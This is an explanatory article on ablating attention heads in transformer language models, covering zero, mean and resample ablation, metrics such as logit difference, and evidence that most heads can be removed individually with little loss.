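# What Ablating Attention Heads Has Shown About Transformer Language Models

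## What an attention head does and what it means to ablate one

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Inside the network, small units called attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test case, has 144 heads. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) searched newer models with up to 1,152.

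Ablating a head means switching it off in a trained model, leaving every other weight unchanged, and measuring what the model does worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, loosely compares this to a knockout experiment in genetics, where biologists disable a gene to learn what it does.

A plot of where a head attends is a good source of guesses about the head, and ablation is a way to test them. Such plots are easy to make and often seem meaningful, but they can mislead. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that in 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that attention patterns quite unlike the ones a model had learned could lead to the same predictions. What ablation can establish depends on what replaces the head and what one measures afterwards.

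### Tokens, layers and logits

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Each position in the text then has its own vector, which the model updates layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

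The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention block, which contains the heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Each of these parts computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. At the top of the stack, the residual stream at a given position is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs added at that position.

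To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results so that they add up to one.

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Each logit is therefore a sum too, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it with one term per head, one per MLP and one for the original token. Before the unembedding, however, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, and the scaling factor depends on all the terms at once. The sum holds only if one treats that factor as fixed, which researchers usually do.

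### One head's output, and why heads add up

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the example sentence "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next token is "Mary". To predict it, the model has to move the name from the start of the sentence to the last position, and only attention heads can move information between positions.

A head does this with four small matrices. Two of them determine where it reads from. One turns the vector at the current position $i$ into a query $q_i$, and the other turns the vector at each position $j$, up to and including the current one, into a key $k_j$. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets:

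$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector, and for each $i$ the weights $A_{ij}$ add up to one. In the example, most of a head's weight at the last position might go to "Mary".

The other two matrices determine what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues break this into steps. The head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual stream $x_j$ at each position. It adds up the values, weighted by attention, into a result vector $r_i$. Then it multiplies the result by its output matrix, which turns a short vector (often 64 or 128 numbers) into one as long as the residual stream:

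$$\text{output}_i = W_O^h \, r_i = W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, v_j$$

The superscript $h$ stands for "this head's own slice", and it matters, because the usual description of a transformer has no such slices. In that version the layer stacks the result vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large matrix $W_O$, which looks as if it mixes the heads together beyond recovery. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, without changing the answer:

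$$W_O \, (r^1; r^2; \dots; r^H) = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots + W_O^H r^H$$

In GPT-2 small, each layer has twelve results of 64 numbers, and its output matrix has twelve blocks of 64 columns. The layer's output is the sum of what its heads would have produced separately. Setting $r^3$ to zero removes the third term and leaves the other eleven unchanged, which is why one can remove a head by itself. The removal has to happen before the results are multiplied by the output matrix. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the layer's output afterwards, which removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's.

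Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. As Kadir and colleagues note, each head still has its own queries, output and term in the sum, so ablating a head's output still removes only that head.

Attention heads are independent of each other only within a layer. A head in layer 5 changes the residual stream that layer 6 takes as input, so removing the head can alter the behaviour of any later component.

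### Three kinds of ablation

Something has to go in the place of the missing output, since the later layers expect a vector there. Write $h(x)$ for the head's output on the text $x$. Following the definitions in Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the three common choices are:

- Zero ablation replaces $h(x)$ with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of $h(x')$ over a reference set of texts $x'$.
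- Resample ablation replaces it with $h(x')$ for a single other text $x'$, drawn at random.

None of these replacements depends on the input text, so the ablated head can no longer pass on information about it. They differ in the values they use in place of the head's output.

Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest and oldest way to ablate it, but Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every text, later components may depend on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with the information that varies between texts. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps the rest. In their example, the ablated head's output still represents a name, but no longer a particular one.

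The definition of mean ablation therefore includes the reference set, which varies between papers more than the shared term suggests. The crudest version pools all positions. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), for example, replaces a head's output at every position with its mean over the token positions of 80 test items. A finer version keeps a separate average for each position, which makes sense when the texts share a layout. Wang and colleagues also tied the average to the task. They generated their sentences from 15 templates and averaged within each template, so a position that held a verb in one sentence held a verb in all the sentences averaged with it. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because one name always appears twice in the original sentences, and averaging over those would have preserved the repetition that the model needs to choose between the names.

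Resample ablation replaces a head's output with a vector the head really produced on another input. The results are noisy, because any single replacement may happen to help or hurt. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 15 alternative prompts. Averaged over those prompts, the ablated layer's contribution fell to about zero, but it varied a lot from one prompt to another. Other teams use less compute. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), each text in a batch of 25 received its neighbour's activations.

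Researchers use the word "resample" differently. Ferrando and colleagues use it for taking the replacement from a deliberately altered version of the same prompt, say with the names changed. Li and Janson call that counterfactual ablation and distinguish it from resampling, because the altered prompt shares most of its tokens with the original and can leak information about it.

Studies also differ in how many token positions they ablate a head at. Kadir and colleagues ablate it at every position, which blocks any influence it might have through earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues ablate it at one chosen position at a time.

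### Logit difference, direct effect and total effect

For tasks with one right answer and an obvious wrong one, the standard measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of the wrong one (here, "Mary" minus "John"). GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56 on the sentences of Wang and colleagues and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 means the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

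*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why this measure is so popular. A component that raises the scores of both names equally doesn't affect it, so it separates the choice between them from the general expectation of a name. It also detects partial damage that accuracy misses when the top answer stays the same. And it is almost a linear function of the residual stream, so researchers can divide it among the heads. Other studies use the loss on ordinary text or accuracy on a task, and the choice of measure can change the result.

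A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the prediction without passing through any later component. For the choice between "Mary" and "John", it is the dot product of the head's output at the last position with the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", with the final scaling held fixed. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to measure the direct effect of a particular ablation by running the model normally, then subtracting the head's real output from the residual stream at the end and adding the replacement, so the change doesn't affect any later layer.

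The total effect is the whole change in the prediction when the replacement happens at the head's own layer and everything after it runs again on the altered input. McGrath and colleagues show that an ordinary ablation measures this effect, which can be larger or smaller than the direct effect. They found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones, as one would expect of components whose output mainly feeds later components. The total effect is smaller than the direct effect when later components make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a head whose direct effect is 0.5 but whose total effect is only 0.2.

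Olsson and colleagues used a measure that falls between the two. They ran the model once and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head zeroed and all the patterns forced to their saved values. Later heads lose what the ablated head would have added to their values, but they still attend to the same positions. This "pattern-preserving" ablation misses any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend, which is a serious omission for some of the heads studied in this literature.

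### A worked example

Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit difference on one prompt and 2.0 on average over the reference set. Everything else in the model adds 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that nothing downstream reacts to the ablation, so the direct and total effects are the same.

The intact model has a logit difference of 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5, which makes the right token about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Zero ablation removes the head's 3.0 and leaves 0.5, so the right token is only 1.6 times as likely. Mean ablation replaces the 3.0 with 2.0 and leaves 2.5, so the right token is 12 times as likely. The head's measured effect on this prompt is therefore 3.0 with zero ablation and 1.0 with mean ablation, a large enough gap that the head could seem either nearly essential to the prediction or only slightly helpful.

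Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The 3.0 measures how much of this prediction depends on the head producing any output at all, and the 1.0 measures how much depends on what the head does differently on this prompt. The remaining 2.0 is the effect of the head's average output, which a fixed vector could supply just as well whatever the prompt. The 3.0 matters to someone who wants to shrink a model by deleting heads without replacing them, while someone who thinks the head found "Mary" in the sentence and copied her name should look at the 1.0. An effect that is the same on every prompt is no evidence that the head found anything.

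The 1.0 depends on the reference texts, though. An average of 2.0 in favour of "Mary" over "John" is plausible if "Mary" is the right answer in most of them. If they use other names at random, the average for a head that only copies names will be about zero, and mean ablation will remove the full 3.0, as zero ablation does.

Resample ablation also gives 2.5, but only when averaged over many draws. A single draw might come from a text on which the head adds 4.0, which would raise the logit difference to 4.5 and make the head look harmful.

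Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a head's output can do damage. It deletes the information the head carried, which is the effect ablation is meant to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by giving them a misleading vector or one unlike any they received in training. To see how much of the measured damage comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm and compared it with other methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, this replacement did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. On this task, then, most of the damage measured by all three methods for a typical component comes from spoofing, and the share is largest for zero ablation.

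### When a finding counts as robust

Because ablation studies involve so many choices, a single result is weak evidence about transformers in general. From here on, "robust" means that separate teams have repeated a finding in several model families, using ablation of random heads as a control, and preferably with more than one kind of ablation.

Replication by separate teams matters because each team brings its own code, prompts and habits. Anthropic published two outside replications alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. One came from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, and the other from a master's student who applied the paper's definition of an induction head to publicly available models.

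It is important to test several model families because related models share quirks. Huang repeated a GPT-2 small experiment in DistilGPT2, and rightly noted that the two have the same architecture, so the repeat is little evidence about other kinds of model. Kadir and colleagues have broader evidence, from five models in the Qwen and Gemma families, although they ran the search only once per model.

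The comparison with random heads is needed because some models break no matter which heads are removed. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing random heads from the same layers of GPT-Neo, an open model of GPT-2's size, caused damage of 97.1% on the study's scale. Any group of heads would have looked vital in that model, so the study treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat, not as evidence.

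Studies most often skip checking whether different kinds of ablation agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) did check this, for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified as important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation of the five heads lowered the score by 40.6% and mean ablation by 36.3%, compared with about 6% for five random heads. The difference between the two ablations is well within the spread across test samples, so the constant part of these heads' output hardly matters. This evidence only partly meets the standard above, because the figures come from one team and one model.

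## How the choice of ablation, metric and control changes the result

Huang tried several of these choices on one simple task, so their effects are easy to compare. Each prompt lists four common English words, adds a full stop and repeats the first three, and GPT-2 small has to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts, using half to pick important heads and the other half to test those picks. Huang measured the log-probability of the right word, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, in nats. Losing 0.1 nats multiplies the probability by about 0.9, and losing one nat multiplies it by about 0.37.

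### Where the zero goes

A correct ablation zeroes a head's result before the output matrix mixes it with the results of the other heads. In the standard software for GPT-2, the attention block returns its output only after this mixing, so it is easy to zero a slice of the mixed vector by mistake. Huang found existing code that did this.

Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. The effects differed between versions by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the effect of ablating a typical head correctly.

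The mistake is hard to notice because the faulty code runs without errors and produces a ranking that looks reasonable. A short test catches it by confirming that the ablation zeroes only one head's values at the input to the output matrix. Some recent studies explicitly report zeroing heads there. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) did so in 17 models and calculated the width of each head's slice from the actual size of the matrix's input, so the same code also handles grouped-query attention.

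### What accuracy can't register

In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of the additions of two numbers between 1 and 20.

Accuracy is nearly useless in both cases. On the additions it is already zero and can't drop further, so every head would look irrelevant, whatever its removal did to the model. On the copying task accuracy has room to fall, but it only changes when another word becomes more probable than the right one. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. If removing a head lowered the log-probability by 0.4 nats, the probability would fall to 29%. In a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, 29% is often still the highest probability, in which case accuracy wouldn't change.

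Log-probability has no such limits. It averaged −7.44 on the additions and could still go lower. But a model that never gets a sum right has no addition skill for ablation to remove, so a change in log-probability on these sums probably reflects something more general, such as how much probability the model gives to a number after an equals sign.

Probability is also continuous, but it cannot fall below zero, so it can miss a head that lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, an early systematic comparison of metrics. They used activation patching, which here works roughly like ablation in reverse. They ran GPT-2 small on an altered version of a Mary-and-John sentence, restored one head's output from the original sentence, and measured how much of the original answer returned.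 One head in the last layer was already known to make the right name less likely, so restoring it should have lowered the original answer's probability. But that probability was only 0.03 in the altered sentence, which left little room for it to fall. The measured effect was −0.022, just short of the −0.027 that Zhang and Nanda required for a detection, whereas the logit difference did detect the head. With a stronger alteration, which reduced the original answer's probability to 0.0005, probability missed both of the known heads of this kind and the logit difference still found them.

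Measuring effects in probability also exaggerates some of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that most effects add up in logits and that probability is exponential in logits, so the same change in logits changes probability a lot near a threshold and very little elsewhere. It recommends using several metrics, at least one of them continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

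### Random heads, matched heads and a second task

Huang took the five heads with the largest effects on the first half of the prompts and measured them again on the second half. Ablating them one at a time raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average. The average increase was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the 2,000 sets came close to 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. So the large effect isn't an accident of which prompts Huang used to choose the heads.

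It's much less clear that the effect in GPT-2 small is specific to copying. Ablating the same five heads also worsened performance on the addition task by about 0.27 nats, two thirds of the drop on the copying task. The gap between the two tasks, 0.139 nats, was larger than for most random sets of heads, but 7.8% of random sets would be expected to match it. In a single larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and the share of random sets expected to match it rose to 27.4% (p = 0.274). The heads chosen in DistilGPT2 do seem to matter more for copying than for addition, since the gap there was large and clear at 0.492 nats, but the evidence for GPT-2 small is too weak to draw the same conclusion.

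The positions of the five heads are another reason for caution. Three are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. The task is a standard test for induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. According to Elhage and colleagues, an induction head depends on information that a head in an earlier layer has written into the residual stream. A head in the first layer has no earlier layer to read from, so three of the five can't be induction heads. Ranking heads by how much ablating them affects an induction task is therefore not enough to identify induction heads.

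*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* may help explain what such early heads do. It found a few heads in Llama and Qwen models, mostly near the start of the network, whose removal impaired almost every ability tested. Zeroing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics scores by 81 points, programming scores by 63 and general language benchmarks by 38. The model kept repeating the same sentence, or answered every programming problem in one test set with a function that checks for prime numbers. Judged by the mathematics score alone, this head would have seemed to be the model's most important one for mathematics.

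The study calls these "universal heads" and excludes them when it looks for heads specific to a task. Identifying them requires testing the same ablations on a second, unrelated task. Ablating other heads in the same layer as a control wouldn't have exposed them, because removing most of those heads does little harm, and a universal head would still look specific to the task.

Removing the heads that remain after this filter lowers math scores much more than general ones. To find these heads without ablating all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B one by one, the study zeroed about 2% of the heads at random, 100 times, and scored the model on 100 GSM8K problems each time. It then estimated each head's share of the damage with a regression that sets most heads' contributions to zero. Removing the top five heads caused the 40.6-point loss on GSM8K mentioned earlier, from 78.5, but lowered the average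 of four general benchmarks by only 1.0. Removing heads chosen on GSM8K also lowered the score on a separate set of arithmetic problems by 60.2 points. Across six Llama and Qwen models, the loss on GSM8K ranged from 22.8 to 60.5 points, and the general loss was never more than 1.3.

The exact list of five is less reliable than these figures suggest. With 100 rounds of ablation, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five heads found by ablating one at a time. Two heads account for most of the damage, about 35 points together, and the choice of the other three is partly noise. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier independently identified the same two heads in the same model, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

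The choice of metric can also determine whether the ablated heads look different from the control heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) zeroed four of the 16 heads in a model's first layer, and accuracy on the study's test task fell from 0.843 to 0.151. Zeroing four other heads in that layer left accuracy at 0.847. On ordinary text, however, zeroing the second set raised the loss by almost as much as zeroing the first, from 1.706 to 1.802 compared with 1.823. Accuracy was limited as a metric too, because zeroing the first four heads left it little room to fall further. Removing all 16 heads lowered it only to 0.129.

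A single random set of heads is a weak control. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* removes heads cumulatively, from one up to all of them, in order of importance and in five random orders. The spread of the random orders shows roughly what to expect by chance, so readers can see whether a chosen set stands out across a range of sizes or only at one.

### Zeros against means

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output on a text $x$ as the sum of two parts:

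$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over the reference texts, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference between its output on the current text and that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, so they should give similar results if $\mu$ is small or if later layers make little use of it.

Mean and zero ablation do give similar results for the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, on both GSM8K and the arithmetic problems. On the arithmetic problems, mean ablation lowered the score by 55.4 points and zero ablation lowered it by 60.2. So most of the damage comes from losing $\delta(x)$. That makes sense for heads that read the numbers in a problem, because the numbers are different every time.

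Whether $\mu$ is small seems to depend on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two ablations on single units instead of heads, using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, the damage from zero ablation and the damage from mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, because the average activations were so close to zero that the two ablations were practically the same operation. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero. If heads behave like units in this respect, zero ablation is least trustworthy in GPT-2, the source of much of the older evidence. Huang used only zero ablation in GPT-2 and says that mean ablation still needs to be tried as a check.

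Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, ran both ablations on heads they selected for classifying the sentiment of Indonesian text. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the selected heads and ablating all the others. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the intact model's, averaged over Indonesian and four local languages. The "low-relevance" heads are those whose estimated contribution to the task was near zero. Every set within a model is the same size, about 63 of 512 heads in the smaller model and 53 of 672 in the larger.

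| Model | Heads | Lost when ablated: zero | Lost when ablated: mean | Kept when all others ablated: zero | Kept when all others ablated: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Selected | 34.6 | 37.3 | 56.7 | 89.1 |
| | Low-relevance | 3.8 | 3.4 | 43.9 | 61.1 |
| | Random | 19.3 | 13.9 | 54.6 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Selected | 16.0 | 29.9 | 64.0 | 90.9 |
| | Low-relevance | 5.6 | 5.8 | 69.9 | 62.1 |
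| | Random | −1.8 | 3.1 | 52.0 | 62.2 |

Of the sets of heads, ablating the selected one did the most damage in both models and with both methods, but the amount of damage was less consistent. In the larger model, mean ablation did nearly twice the damage of zero ablation, contrary to the common view that zero ablation is harsher. This may be partly because Nur'aini and colleagues had trimmed the selected set using a score based on mean ablation, which favoured heads that look important by that method.

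The reverse test is less reliable because it keeps only 53 heads and replaces more than 600, so the result depends heavily on the replacement. The selected heads preserve far more of the larger model's accuracy than any other set when the replacements are means, but less than the low-relevance heads when the replacements are zeros.

Park and colleagues studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They wanted to compare heads that had become active with that training against heads active only in the original model. In a pilot on competition mathematics, replacing five heads of either kind with their mean outputs lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. Mean ablation therefore showed no difference between the two groups, so they set head outputs to zero in the main experiments.

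The pilot suggests that $\delta(x)$, the part of the output that varies from text to text, matters about equally in both groups. If zero ablation then separates the groups, the difference comes largely from $\mu$, which carries no information about the problem. Park and colleagues say they switched because of a practical problem with the averages. They averaged the outputs at each position, but in free-form solutions the 400th token may belong to the set-up of one problem and the final answer of another. The average therefore mixes unrelated stages of reasoning, and may disturb the model in much the same way whichever heads receive it.

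Zero ablation didn't cleanly separate the groups either. On the same competition problems, removing the new reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while removing the original model's heads lowered it to 53.0. On a harder competition, AIME 2025, the order was reversed. The intact model scored 26.6, compared with 16.6 without the new reasoning heads and 23.3 without the original model's heads. Removing a third group, taken from a circuit for trivia questions, brought the score to exactly zero on all four benchmarks. This floor effect looks more like a broken model than a lost skill. In the 7-billion-parameter version, no group was essential. Removing any of the three raised the score on AIME 2024 from 40.0 to at least 50.0 and changed the other scores by less than 7 points. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen heads, so it's hard to know how much of any difference to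 attribute to the groups. Zero ablation gives bigger contrasts, but that alone isn't a reason to prefer it.

### Vectors the model never saw

Zero ablation is likely to cause what Li and Janson call spoofing, because a head's output is almost never exactly zero during training. Huang acknowledges that this could explain part of the damage in GPT-2, and it is the most common objection to zero ablation.

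Zhang and Nanda found some early evidence that unnatural inputs can disrupt how a model normally works. To hide a name in the Mary-and-John sentences, they either swapped it for the other name or added strong random noise to its vector. The heads that copy the answer normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. They behaved as usual after a swap, with the names exchanged, but noise split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Noise also made one early head that normally helps with the task appear to harm it. Zhang and Nanda thought ablations could have the same effect, though they didn't test any.

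Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its real output from another text, but this can still put the model in a state it never normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two numbers inside a model always fall within a disc of radius $r$. One real text gives the point $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$, measured from the centre. Taking the first number from the first text and the second number from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The paper shows that the same thing happens for nearly any shape except a box lined up with the axes. Resampling a head mixes values in this way, since it takes one block of the stacked head results from another text and leaves the rest unchanged.

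Grant and colleagues call the difference between an unnatural vector and natural ones harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave unused. In the worst case, those pathways produce the behaviour the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason. Whether a difference counts as harmful also depends on what the researcher is claiming.

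One response is to look for a better replacement. In 2024, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. By construction, no other replacement that ignores the input can do less. They also compared how different methods rank the components of GPT-2 small with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which keeps inputs fairly natural. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. So zero ablation distorts the order of the components as well as the size of the effects, at least in GPT-2. The drawback of optimal ablation is that it requires training a new constant for every component and task.

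A simpler way to test whether the damage comes only from giving the model unnatural activations is to ablate random heads as a control. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing five random heads did only about a seventh as much damage on GSM8K as zeroing the selected five. Unnatural activations alone can't explain a gap that large unless the selected heads produce much larger outputs, so that zeroing them disrupts the model more. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their means, which is unnatural in a different way, did nearly the same damage as zeroing them, which makes that explanation less likely.

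*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured the size of the disruption. The experiment replaced whole vectors, not single heads, in Gemma 3, at one position in the text and at the position right after it. The vectors at both positions were equally similar to their normal values (0.999 on a scale where 1 is identical). The first replacement recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, and the second recovered none. This is good evidence against general disruption as the explanation. It's not quite conclusive, because two shifts of the same size can point in different directions, and according to Grant and colleagues, the direction determines whether a shift does harm.

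Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones is an open problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) constructs cases where the answer is known and scores detection methods on them. As a remedy, Grant and colleagues proposed a training penalty that keeps altered vectors close to natural ones, but the paper notes that this reduces the shifts overall without targeting the harmful ones.

Park and colleagues respond to the objection by making a narrower claim. They take a large drop in performance under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs those heads when nothing replaces them, not as a measure of what the heads compute. The objection doesn't apply when the goal is to shrink a model by deleting heads.

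## Most heads can be removed with little loss

The oldest repeated finding from head ablation is that most heads seem to matter little. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested an English-to-French translation model. Unlike GPT-2, it has two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one. They zeroed the encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. The most harmful removal lowered the score by 0.53 points.

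Their other model was BERT, a 2018 Google model with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of its heads could also be removed with little loss. Cutting any one of BERT's layers from twelve heads to its single best head made no significant difference either. The same cut was harmless in most layers of the translation model, but it lowered the score by 13.56 points in the last layer where the decoder attends to the encoder's output.

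In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) looked at which heads remain when most are removed. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a trainable gate and continued training the model with a penalty for every open gate. With only ten of its 48 encoder heads, an English–Russian translation model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its original score. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

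The remaining heads mostly had specialized roles. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some to a grammatically related word such as a verb's subject, and one in the first layer to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 heads left, the model still had at least one head in each of these roles.

The encoder kept training while it lost heads, so this experiment isn't a plain ablation. Some of the heads that attended to neighbouring tokens began to track grammar as well. A translation model can therefore work with few heads if it keeps training as the others are removed, but that doesn't mean the other 38 were useless in the original model.

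### Four meanings of "removable"

When a paper calls a head redundant, it may mean any of these:

- The head is removable alone. Ablating it costs little as long as every other head stays.
- The head is removable together with others. Ablating the whole set at once costs little.
- The head is removable for one task. Ablating it costs little on the test in question, whatever it does elsewhere.
- The head is idle. It contributes nothing on any input.

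The evidence for the four claims is very uneven. Michel and colleagues removed a single head at a time, and their results support the claim that most heads can be removed individually with little loss. People often cite the same results for the other three claims.

### Removing one head

Newer models give much the same result. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed heads one at a time in three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3 model, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They did this for every head in four layers of each model and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Many removals did not change accuracy, and some raised it.

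The gains may be partly due to chance. The largest one that Nguyen and colleagues single out is a 16% rise on counting and probability problems after removing one head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. But testing all 12 heads in each of four layers on seven subjects gives 336 comparisons, and the subsets average only about 71 problems. With that many noisy comparisons, the largest gain will look impressive even if no head hurts performance. The paper prints all the scores for another layer of the same model, where 9 of 12 removals lowered the precalculus score and 8 lowered the algebra score, while nearly all raised the geometry score.

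In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ablated single heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Most removals again had little effect. Gemma was the most sensitive, which they attribute to its having only 272 heads, compared with 1,024 in Llama and 1,152 in Qwen.

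A few heads are exceptions. Removing head 3 of the first layer brought accuracy on MATH500 to nearly zero in three of the four models. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) had to analyse one first-layer head in Gemma-7B separately because it was so critical that it distorted their results on removing groups of heads. The "universal" heads in Llama and Qwen are also exceptions.

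With those exceptions, separate teams have found that most heads can be removed one at a time with little loss in translation models, BERT, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. All of these tests used zero ablation, which usually exaggerates the damage from removing a head. This is less of a problem for claims that a head is dispensable than for claims that it is important, because a head that can be zeroed with little loss can probably be ablated by gentler methods with little loss too.

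### Why harmless removals add up

Suppose two heads each add 2.0 to the logit difference, and the rest of the model subtracts 1.0. The intact difference is 3.0. Removing either head leaves 1.0, so the model still gets the answer right. Removing both leaves −1.0, and the model gets the answer wrong. An experimenter who ablates one head at a time and counts right answers would list both as removable.

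The same thing happens with many small contributions. If 40 heads add 0.1 each and the rest of the model again subtracts 1.0, the difference is 3.0. Removing one head lowers it to 2.9, a change few experiments would detect. Removing 30 lowers it to zero, and the model then gives the two tokens equal probability.

In both examples, the ablation doesn't change how the remaining parts behave. In real models, backup heads can take over part of a missing head's work, which makes removing one head look even less harmful.

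Michel and colleagues found in their own models that removing heads together had different effects from removing them one at a time. They removed heads cumulatively, 10% at a time, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive. Performance did not drop noticeably until 20% of heads were gone in the translation model and 40% in BERT, after which it fell sharply. Removing heads in order of the damage each had done alone worked worse, so a head's individual score is not the best guide to which heads can be removed as a group.

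Ablating heads together can also do less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating them separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* divides a group of cooperating heads into its five strongest induction heads and the rest. In the four models where ablating the five alone did damage, the damage from ablating each part separately added up to well over the damage from ablating the whole group. This would be expected if both parts are needed for the same process, because once one is removed, removing the other does no further damage.

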